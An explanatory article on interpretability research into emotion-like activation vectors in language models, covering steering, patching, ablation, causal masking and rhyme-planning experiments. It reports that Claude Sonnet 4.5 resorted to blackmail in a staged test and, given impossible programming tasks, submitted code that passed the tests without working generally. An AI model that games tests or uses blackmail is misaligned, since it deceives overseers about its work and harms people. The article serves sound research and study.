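# Emotion-Like Activations in Language Models: Telling Causes from Pattern Matching

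## What is an emotion-like activation, and what would make it a cause?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. An emotion-like activation is a pattern in the network's intermediate calculations that corresponds to an emotion concept such as "desperate" or "calm". The "desperate" pattern may appear when a story describes a desperate character, when a user is in trouble, or when the model is working on a task it cannot complete.

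Researchers found an early example of such a pattern in 2017, a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained only to predict the next byte of text, as Hollowell notes in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). The present debate began in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published Sofroniew and colleagues' study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports patterns for 171 emotion concepts. It also reports that changing some of them changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in a staged test.

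Showing that an activation pattern matches an emotion concept takes different evidence from showing that it influences what the model writes, because a pattern can match the concept closely and still have no influence.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream into a later token's stream, so the vector at the end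 of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

"Activation" here means the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Gemma 2 27B, the open Google model that Hollowell studied, has 46 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,608 numbers. Researchers take many of their readings at the pre-reply position, the last token before the reply, when the model has processed the whole prompt.

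### How researchers build an emotion vector

Researchers look for fear in a combination of all the numbers in an activation, because no single number represents it. Such a combination is called a direction, and one that grows when fear is relevant is called an emotion vector. Anthropic's researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

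Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma with newly generated stories. Claude wrote 12 stories for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Every emotion gets the same topics, so differences in subject matter should largely cancel. Stories were not allowed to name their own emotion. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. None of the 300 named it.

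For each story, the researcher takes the residual stream at a given layer and averages it over all tokens from the 50th onward, since by then the story has established its emotion. Averaging these results over all stories about one emotion gives an emotion mean, m(e). Subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions, m, gives the emotion vector:

v(e) = m(e) − m

This leaves what distinguishes stories about this emotion from emotional stories in general. To clean up the vectors, the researcher then runs emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, finds enough of the main directions of variation to account for half the variance in those activations, and removes these directions from every emotion vector. In Gemma, this removed 18% of the raw variance. Both studies did their main analysis about two thirds of the way through the model, which is layer 31 in Gemma.

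Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and the story averages are (3,1) for "afraid", (1,1) for "sad" and (2,4) for "joyful". Their mean is (2,2), so the "afraid" vector is (3,1) − (2,2) = (1,−1). The "sad" vector is (−1,−1) and the "joyful" vector is (0,2). To read a new activation, (1,2), along the "afraid" vector, we multiply the matching entries and add the results: 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. (Many researchers also divide by the vector's length, which only changes the scale of the readings.) The negative sign means that the activation points away from "afraid". Adding twice the "afraid" vector to the activation gives (1,2) + (2,−2) = (3,0), which has a reading of 3.

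The rise from −1 to 3 follows from the arithmetic, as it would for any activation, so it isn't evidence about the model. Evidence comes only from what the later layers do when they receive (3,0) instead of (1,2). Adding the "afraid" vector in this model also lowers the reading along "joyful", here from 4 to 0, because the two vectors partly oppose each other.

The choice of what to subtract also matters. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracted the average for neutral text and found no model in which opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, pointed in opposing directions. One possible reason is that vectors computed this way still contain whatever all emotional stories share. In the invented model, if neutral text averaged (0,0), the "afraid" and "joyful" vectors would be (3,1) and (2,4), with a cosine similarity of 0.71 on a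 scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). Subtracting the overall mean instead gives −0.71. Jeong also points to another cause, which is that a model's activations tend to crowd into a narrow cone whatever the text.

The source material also affects the vector. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same method to models that process both text and images, first with stories and then with pictures such as faces. Within one model, the two vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. A vector is labeled "fear" because researchers averaged examples of fear to make it. Showing that the model uses that direction to represent fear requires separate evidence.

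### Four methods and the questions they answer

A probe is a measurement that reads a concept from activations. The simplest kind is projection onto an emotion vector, as in the example; other probes are small classifiers that researchers train on labelled activations. A probe shows whether the information is present. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models from Alibaba and trained a classifier on only the eight readings for each text. It separated positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. But the researchers built that classifier, and the model itself may never use the information the classifier relies on. Asking the model for the answer doesn't help much either. As Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) point out in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, correct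 labels show that a model can identify emotions but give little insight into how it represents them.

Steering means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. The activation h becomes h + s·v, where v is the vector and s sets the strength. This tests whether adding more of that direction is enough to shift the output without changing the prompt. Strengths vary widely between studies. Khan and colleagues changed each activation by 1 to 5% of its length, while Xing and colleagues usually added a vector half as long as the average activation at the same layer. Both also tried random directions of the same size, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the network's behavior.

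In activation patching, the researcher replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another to see what changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds. They recorded an early component's activation while the network processed the sound of a vacuum cleaner, then inserted it into a run on the sound of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Patching in this direction tests whether the vacuum-cleaner activation is sufficient. Inserting the rain activation into the vacuum-cleaner run would test whether the vacuum-cleaner activation was necessary.

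An advantage of patching is that it inserts only values the network actually produced. But it transfers all the information in an activation at once, which makes it hard to isolate emotion. Suppose a user reports a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and a researcher copies the activation from just before the reply into a run where the dose was safe. If the reply becomes alarmed, the activation carried enough information to produce alarm. But that information may have included the size of the dose as well as any representation of fear.

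Ablation removes a component or a direction to test whether a behaviour needs it. The researcher can set an activation to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or subtract only the part that lies along one vector. In the two-number model, subtracting the "afraid" part of (1,2) leaves (1.5,1.5), which has no component along "afraid". Khan and colleagues removed all eight emotion directions together and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random directions that disturbed the activations equally. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Probes reach about 90% accuracy, so the emotion directions hold a good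 deal of information about sentiment, but the losses from removing them are small, so the models can mostly do without them for this task. Other tasks may depend on them more. Xing and colleagues found that removing the emotion directions impaired the recognition of emotions in images substantially more than removing random ones.

A model can also need a representation and still lose little when it is ablated, because a network can store the same information twice. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a network writes a value y into both coordinates of an activation, (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a newly trained one recovers y. Performance collapses if later layers use the first coordinate, even though y is still in the activation, and stays the same if they use the second, even though the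 model needs y. Jiang observed this recovery in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest, where a new probe trained on the ablated activations did as well as before. The remedy is to remove one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, and then measure the damage. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy this way, compared with less than 3% when the same number of random directions was removed. Deleting a single "desperate" vector is therefore a weak test of whether a model needs its representation of desperation.

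### A cause is something one can change

Steering, patching and ablation share an idea of causation that philosophers and statisticians call interventionist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the dial and also brings the storm, so the dial predicts the storm very well, but moving the dial by hand does not change the weather. Pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | low) is the probability of a storm given that one observes a low reading, and P(storm | do(low)) is the probability given that one sets the dial low. The first is high, while the second is the same as if nobody had touched the dial.

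An activation in a language model is a cause of the output if changing the activation, with everything else fixed, changes the output. The size of the effect is the difference between the outputs at two values of the activation, in a given set of circumstances. The circumstances matter because the same change along the "desperate" direction might have no effect on the model's answer to a geography question but a large effect on its output when it is given an impossible task.

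To make "everything else fixed" precise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for a clean intervention on a variable. The intervention alone must determine the variable's new value. It must affect the outcome only through that variable, a condition that fails when patients recover because they received a pill and not because of the drug in it. Whatever prompted the intervention must not influence the outcome by another path. Finally, the other causes of the outcome must keep their values.

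Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the input and the intervention together determine all the activations and the output. (A chatbot usually draws its next token at random from the output probabilities, so researchers compare either the probabilities or many sampled replies.) A researcher can therefore run the same prompt with and without the edit, keeping everything else identical, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Steering still falls somewhat short of an ideal intervention. It shifts the activation by some amount instead of setting its value, so the result depends partly on the prompt. More seriously, steering may change other things that affect the reply. In the two-number example, pushing towards "afraid" also lowered "joyful", so either change could have altered the reply.

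Whole activations satisfy the definition trivially, because all layers communicate through the residual stream and replacing an activation will very often change the output. The disputed claim is that the part of the activation lying along an emotion vector affects the output, both in ordinary operation and when an experimenter changes it. If mention of a dangerous dose raises the "afraid" activation, and this in turn makes the reply more urgent, the activation mediates the effect of the situation. If the dose raises the activation and makes the reply urgent by separate paths, the dose is a common cause and the activation does not cause the urgency. It is also possible that part of the effect passes through the activation and part bypasses it.

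### Three rival explanations

Surface pattern matching means responding to emotion words or other superficial cues rather than to the meaning of the text. An "afraid" vector that did this would respond to "scared" and "trembling" even in a sentence that denies any fear. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) discusses the extreme version as the keyword-spotting hypothesis. The story recipe partly guards against this by forbidding a story about fear from naming the emotion, but the story can still contain other words associated with fear. Hollowell found much of Gemma's arrangement of emotions already present in the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that tokens have before any layer has combined them. The main axis in the embeddings correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Texts that convey an emotion without emotion vocabulary, such as those in *AIPsy-Affect*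 (2026), provide a more direct check. Steering cannot rule out surface pattern matching because it bypasses whatever normally triggers the activation, so a vector that only detects words could still have a strong effect on the reply.

Training-data mimicry means reproducing how people in the training text write and act when emotional. Anthropic accepts much of this explanation. It argues in its summary that a network which predicts human writing needs some grasp of how an angry customer's message differs from a satisfied one's, and it compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's emotions shapes the performance. Whether mimicry conflicts with the causal claim depends on how the model imitates. If it goes straight from desperate-sounding prompts to desperate-sounding replies, and the emotion vector only activates alongside, then the vector doesn't cause the replies. If the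 model first computes which emotion applies and then writes accordingly, it is still imitating, but the vector is part of how it does so and helps cause the reply.

The situational-context hypothesis holds that emotion vectors are partial readings of how the model represents its situation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that this representation covers how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether consequences are reversible. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories will pick up some of this, but it will also miss a lot. In Gemma, 171 vectors that sum to zero can span at most 170 of the 4,608 dimensions, and a difference that lies wholly outside those 170 leaves every emotion reading unchanged. This rival explanation is harder to rule out by experiment than the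 other two. In one form, the situation causes both the emotion reading and the behaviour, and the reading itself has no effect. In another, the emotion vector overlaps with the representation that drives behaviour, so steering works and the direction does have a causal role, but the name "desperate" misdescribes what it represents.

### Causal influence and feeling

None of these methods measures experience. A probe reads activations, and the other three compare outputs. Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The company states that its findings do not show whether language models feel anything, and Jeong adopts the term with the same reservation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which deals with the assessment of consciousness in AI, describes a reading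 on which emotion vectors are evidence of what models have imitated and do not count in favour of consciousness. Even on that reading, the vectors could still cause behaviour. A direction could pass every interventionist test in a system that feels nothing, and steering, patching and ablation would not detect a feeling that had no effect on the output.

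## What does it prove that the activation comes before the output?

Emotion vectors often become active before a model has written any of its reply. This looks like evidence that the activation helps produce the reply, since causes come before their effects. The strength of that evidence depends on what "before" means, because a language model's computation runs in more than one order.

### Layers, tokens and steps

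For each token, the model runs its layers in order, so an activation at layer 31 can depend on what layers 1 to 30 computed but not on what layer 32 will compute. The model also writes a reply in order, finishing each token before it starts the next. A long task is further divided into successive steps. In a programming job, for example, the model writes code, a separate program tests it, the results go into the model's input, and the model tries again. One such step can take thousands of tokens, each with its own pass through the layers.

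An activation can come early in one of these orders and late in another. Hollowell read Gemma's emotion vectors at layer 31 of 46. At the pre-reply position, such a reading comes before every word of the reply but after thirty layers of processing, which may already have determined what sort of reply will follow. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying how models represent possible futures, makes the same distinction. An activation is "pre-output" if the researcher recorded it before the response appeared, even if the model had already committed itself internally. Sion also warns against treating layers as moments in time, as in a brain recording, because they are successive transformations of the same material.

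### What causal masking guarantees

Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones and never the other way. Designers enforce this with causal masking, which hides all later positions from the computation at any given position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the output at position i as

ŷ(i) = G(x(1), …, x(i))

where x(1) to x(i) are the tokens up to and including position i, and G is the model's computation there. No later token appears on the right-hand side. The mask restricts every activation at position i in the same way.

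Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens, so the reply begins at token 51. The activation at position 50 depends on the model's weights and on tokens 1 to 50, so later text cannot alter it. If a researcher ran the prompt through the model once with a kind reply attached and once with a cold one, the "loving" reading at position 50 would be the same both times. This is why Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could run finished transcripts through their models in a single pass and still recover the activations from before the first word of the response.

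Reply tokens that the model has not yet written cannot cause an activation at the pre-reply position. This follows from the architecture, so no experiment is needed to show it.

Training complicates the picture slightly. The model processes texts whose continuations already exist, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction errors at all positions together. Wu and colleagues show that the computation at position i is corrected for the errors at that position and at every later one. An activation may therefore have its present form because it once helped to predict what came later in similar texts. Those texts influence the activation through the weights, but the reply that the model is about to write still has no influence on it.

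The prompt also fully determines the activation before the reply. Suppose a model answers the same prompt ten times and, because it draws its tokens at random, writes seven urgent replies and three calm ones. The "afraid" reading before the reply is the same in all ten runs, so it cannot explain why some replies were urgent and others calm. Any correlation between pre-reply readings and replies comes from comparing different prompts, which usually differ in more than the emotion they suggest.

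### Where the guarantee ends

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input. If a reply opens with "I'm so sorry", the activation at "sorry" comes after the model has written that word and before it writes the next. A high "loving" reading at that point may reflect the word just written, the words to come, or both.

Anthropic reports that when a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now", the "loving" vector is active before Claude's sympathetic reply and stays active during it. The reply cannot have produced the activation that came before it, but it may well have helped to sustain it afterwards, because reading emotional text is enough to activate an emotion vector. In the staged blackmail test, for example, the "desperate" vector became active while the model was only reading other people's emails, such as one in which an executive begs a colleague to keep quiet about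 an affair.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) found activations before the reply in a much smaller open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as "My dog passed away", and read 12 emotion vectors at the last token of each. The intended emotion had the highest reading in 9 of the 12. The model wrote no reply in this test, so the activations could not have come from one, but the test also can't show whether they would have influenced one.

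Anthropic's other timing observation comes from giving Claude programming problems with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and it submitted code that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. The "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests had passed.

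The order doesn't prove that the activation caused the cheating, though it resembles a story in which mounting desperation leads to cheating. By the time of the spike, the model's input already contained its failed code, the test results, and whatever it had written about them. To show that the activation came before the idea of cheating, a researcher would need to find the rise before the model's first words about a shortcut, but the summary describes the curve only in outline. Even if the rise came earlier, the failures could have caused both the activation and the cheating. Each failure leaves fewer honest options to try, which could make cheating more likely, and also makes the transcript more like the stories from which the "desperate" vector came.

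The fall at the end shows that Claude's output can affect the activation. Claude's shortcut made the tests pass, the results entered its input, and the activation dropped. Anthropic also found that emotion vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text and do not track a lasting mood. The rising curve is therefore better understood as a series of measurements, each taken on a longer and more discouraging transcript, than as a single state that builds up.

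An experimenter could separate some of these influences by rewriting the model's own remarks in neutral language while leaving the code and test results unchanged. If the reading stayed just as high, the emotional wording would not explain it. Finer timing would help less, because the order in which two activations rise does not show which one the later computation uses. The same limit applies to Peiris's proposal to time the "desperate" vector against features extracted without emotion labels. Anthropic used steering, not timing, to test whether the "desperate" vector drives the behavior or only correlates with it.

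### What could produce the same timing

As in the case of the dangerous painkiller dose, the prompt may be a common cause that activates the "loving" vector and separately makes consoling phrases more likely. The vector would then activate before every consoling reply without contributing to any of them.

The prompt determines the activation before the reply, so a reading of that activation may predict the reply without adding any information beyond the prompt. Sion found this problem in small symbolic worlds where a model had to choose between paths. A probe on the activations correctly identified where an unchosen path would have led for both members of a matched pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A fair test of the "loving" vector would measure whether it predicts sympathetic replies better than the user's words do.

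Alternatively, the model might settle on a sympathetic reply earlier in its computation, and the emotion vector might reflect that choice. The activation could then predict the reply better than anything in the prompt's wording without influencing the reply. This explanation requires models to plan ahead, and researchers have studied whether they do, mostly by having them write poems.

### Planning a rhyme

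A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of planning because the rhyme comes at the end of the second line, several words after the model starts writing it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts improvising, where the model writes the line word by word and finds a rhyme when it reaches the end, with planning, where it picks the rhyme first and writes towards it.

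*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that prompted much of this work. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". (A feature is a direction that a separate network finds when it learns to split activations into simpler parts.) When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in a further test on 25 poems, inserting a feature for some other word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. Lindsey's team found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems, which could mean that their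 method missed some or that the model does not always plan.

The case for planning in Haiku rests on these interventions. So far, the evidence from newer Claude models is closer to what a probe provides. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic translated activations into ordinary text and found that Claude Opus 4.6 represented "rabbit" as its rhyme ahead of time.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to predict a later token from an activation does not show that the model planned that token. The future tokens of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on are easy to predict, but nobody would say that the model plans them. For planning, they require that a representation of the later word cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

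Hanna and Ameisen's simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) shows that models have this information. At the point where a model chooses the article, a probe on its late layers ranked the word after the article in its top five about 90% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use such information. When they set the features for "accountant" in Alibaba's Qwen3 models to zero, the correct "an" became less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening the features often corrected the mistake. The same interventions did almost nothing in sentences that called for "a". An activation that precedes and predicts a word can therefore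 affect the choice of article in one sentence but have almost no effect in another of the same form.

### A rhyme that is readable but unused

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) report the clearest example of an activation that precedes and predicts the output without causing it. They gave models from three families a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and trained probes to predict the rhyme of the second line from the activation at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models seemed to be preparing something specific to the poem.

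Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme and checked which rhyme the model wrote. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line used the inserted rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was close to zero at every layer, although the rhyme had been easy to decode there with probes. Patching the activation at the last word of the first line worked well in both of these models.

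In those two models, the word "fright" is a common cause of both the activation at the line break and the rhyme. Attention copies information about the word's sound to the line break, where a probe detects it, but the rhyme depends on the activation at "fright" itself. In Gemma, the rhyme depends on the activation at the last word until about layer 30, and on the activation at the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads. They could not have distinguished Gemma from the other two models using the probe results alone.

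Like the line break, the pre-reply position comes at the end of a passage, where attention can gather information from the whole prompt. A probe may therefore find an emotion at that position even if the later tokens of the reply get their information directly from the user's words.

Maar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They steered 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters, by adding a vector at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in the second line and the words leading up to it. A line that had begun "Soaring above" and ended in "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". But they chose the layer and position that worked best for each model, and the position could be either the line break or the last word before it. Ma and Rui read their results as showing that most of these models hold information about the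 rhyme at that last word. If so, the two studies' results are largely consistent. An early activation controls the rhyme, but in most models that activation is not at the line break. The findings still differ on how far the models prepare for the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests on Qwen3 models, steering often changed the rhyme, but the words before it did not suit the new rhyme any better.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in small open models and found that an activation can strongly affect the next word without affecting the words after it. Inserting a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break made that word the first one of the new line in 703 of 720 samples from Gemma 2 2B, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. In the same model, Jacopin replaced the whole activation at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that was identical except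 for the rhyme word. The second line took the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could be due to chance. Jacopin concludes that models of this size may be too small to plan as Claude does.

A "loving" activation at the pre-reply position could behave similarly. It might strongly affect whether a reply opens with "I'm so sorry" but affect the advice in the third paragraph only through the opening words, which the model reads back as it continues. Experiments that score only the overall tone of a reply would not distinguish this indirect effect from a direct one.

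### Why activations predict later words at all

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why an activation contains information about words further ahead. Under pre-caching, the model computes something to help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful for later tokens too.

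To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later positions did not lead to corrections at earlier ones, so training did not reward preparing anything in advance. They first tested an artificial task in which preparation helps. At each position the model receives a random number x and usually has to repeat it. Occasionally it has to add up the values of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each value. When the sum was required one time in ten, ordinary models had an error of 0.016 and myopic models an error of 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Ordinary training had therefore taught the models to pre-cache. On natural language, the difference between ordinary and myopic models was small at the size of GPT-2, and this favors breadcrumbs, but the difference grew with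 scale.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) tested the idea on individual features in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at a time and compared the change in the model's next-token prediction with the changes in its later predictions. A feature that mainly affects the later predictions is probably a product of pre-caching. They also trained predictors for tokens up to five places beyond the next one. These predictors tended to rely on the less pre-cached features, which the researchers call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Pre-caching does not seem to be the main reason that upcoming words are readable in advance, but it still happens. In very small models that they trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29.

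Breadcrumbs would explain emotion vectors without requiring the model to plan ahead. To choose the first word of a reply to someone in distress, a model needs to represent that a gentle tone is appropriate. The same information helps predict the next fifty words, since the same tone suits them. The activation is still a cause of part of the reply, because it helps choose the first word, and later computation can use it too. The two hypotheses are about how training produced the information, not whether later tokens use it in a given case.

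How far ahead models look also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations before the output mostly concerned the next few tokens in artificial grammar tasks, but concerned tokens much further ahead in path-finding tasks.

### Decisions that precede the reasoning

A sympathetic reply is more like a general decision about how to respond than a particular rhyme. Researchers have found such decisions in activations too, even when the model goes on to reason at length. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats this as an established result.

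In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and told them to think step by step. They used a probe to predict each final answer from the activation at the last token before the reasoning. The probe's score is how often it ranks a case that will end in "yes" above one that will end in "no", so 0.5 is chance. It scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. When a model has to work out its answer in the text, the activation beforehand contains less information about that answer. The same is probably true of emotion vectors, so readings taken before a reply should be more informative about a short message of comfort than about how a long programming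 task will end.

Esakkiraja and colleagues obtained similar scores, above 0.9 in every case, for predicting whether a model would call an external tool. They also steered models along the direction that separated calling a tool from not calling one. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. One steered model, asked to play a song with only a volume control available, justified setting the volume to 100. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) examines a related possibility, that a model which has seen a hint commits to the hinted answer at once and then argues for it, and trains probes to detect this before the reasoning starts.

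These results make it plausible that an emotion vector could reflect a reply the model has already settled on, but they do not show that the activation before the reply settles it. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both kept adding their vectors while the model was writing, so the effect may have arisen at any point during the reply. Cox et al. acknowledge that part of the effect could come from the vector directly influencing the final answer, and they leave open whether they edited a commitment the model had made in advance.

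They also doubt that the model stores anything as specific as "my answer is no". The direction they found was associated with general concepts such as "impossible", which can determine the answer once the model applies them to the question. For emotions, there may likewise be little difference between representing a situation and having chosen a reply. If representing that someone needs comfort is enough to make the model offer it, that representation already amounts to a decision to comfort them.

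### The same timing with different causes

A hypothetical example shows how much timing can prove. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 threatening prompts and 100 ordinary ones. It writes urgent replies to 80 of the threatening prompts and 20 of the ordinary ones. An "afraid" activation is present before the reply on every threatening prompt and absent on every ordinary one. The observed probability of an urgent reply is therefore 80% when the activation is present, written P(urgent | active), and 20% when it is absent, written P(urgent | inactive).

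The researchers now switch the activation off on the threatening prompts, by setting it to its usual value on ordinary ones and leaving everything else alone. They also try the reverse, switching it on for the ordinary prompts. The results depend on how the prompt, the activation and the reply are connected:

| How the prompt leads to urgency | Threatening prompts, no intervention | Threatening prompts, activation off | Ordinary prompts, no intervention | Ordinary prompts, activation on |
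|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely by other paths | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Entirely through the activation | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Half through the activation, half by other paths | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

In the top row, the prompt causes both the activation and the output, and the activation has no effect on the output. In the middle row, the threat affects the output only through the activation, so removing the activation makes the model respond to threatening prompts as it does to ordinary ones. The bottom row assumes that the two contributions add up, so the activation accounts for 30 of the 60 percentage points. Without an intervention, the three models behave identically, and measuring the timing more precisely would not distinguish them.

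The pattern would be more misleading if an early layer determined whether the reply would be urgent and the "afraid" activation at a later layer merely reflected that result. The activation would then be present before the 80 urgent replies to threatening prompts and the 20 urgent replies to ordinary ones, and absent before all the others. It would predict urgency perfectly, better than in any row of the table. Yet switching it off would still leave 80 urgent replies to the threatening prompts, because the later layers would depend on the early layer's result and not on the activation.

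In a real model, if the rate stayed at 80%, the researchers would need to check whether the network held a second copy of the same information, as in Jiang's experiments. If it fell to 20%, they would need to check that they had not removed something else along with the fear. In all of these cases, the activation comes before the reply, and causal masking means the reply could not have produced it. The researchers can learn whether the activation produced the reply only by changing the activation.

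## Do the activations respond to meaning or to emotion words?

To interpret an experiment that changes an activation, we need to know what the activation normally responds to. The clinical psychologist Michael Keeman opens *AIPsy-Affect* with the example of a probe that gives a high reading on "I am absolutely furious about this" and a low one on a neutral sentence. The model may have represented anger, or it may only have registered the word "furious". Both explanations predict the same readings on any text that names its emotion, so testing more texts of that kind can't show which is correct.

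Much of the earlier research used such texts, including Reddit comments and crowdsourced accounts in which people name what they felt. Keeman counts Anthropic's stories among them, which is unfair because Anthropic's instructions, which Hollowell reprints, forbid the emotion word and its direct synonyms. They tell the writer to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The stories can still contain other words associated with the emotion.

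### How much words alone can explain

A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word the same way wherever it appears. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a text gives a summary that ignores word order and grammar. For example, "The boy is alive and the dog is dead" has the same average as "The dog is alive and the boy is dead".

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies such averages to stories written under Anthropic's ban. It reports results as AUROC, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe scores two emotional texts at 0.9 and 0.6 and two neutral texts at 0.7 and 0.2, the emotional text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

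Directions built only from the static vectors of the emotion labels reached a mean AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the stories. They picked the right emotion out of twelve 28 to 33% of the time, three to four times the chance rate. Directions built from averaged stories raised the AUC by another 0.04 to 0.13 and worked on topics not used to build them. A word list can therefore reproduce several findings that seem to require a concept of emotion, namely that the emotion can be decoded, that the decoding works on new topics, and that it still works when naming the emotion is forbidden.

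Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found that stories about opposite concepts are even easier to tell apart by their words. They generated matched stories for 1,036 pairs of concepts, such as compassion and cruelty, keeping the premise and characters the same within each match. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases distinguished the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. Removing 107 common function words barely changed this. In the English stories, "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one.

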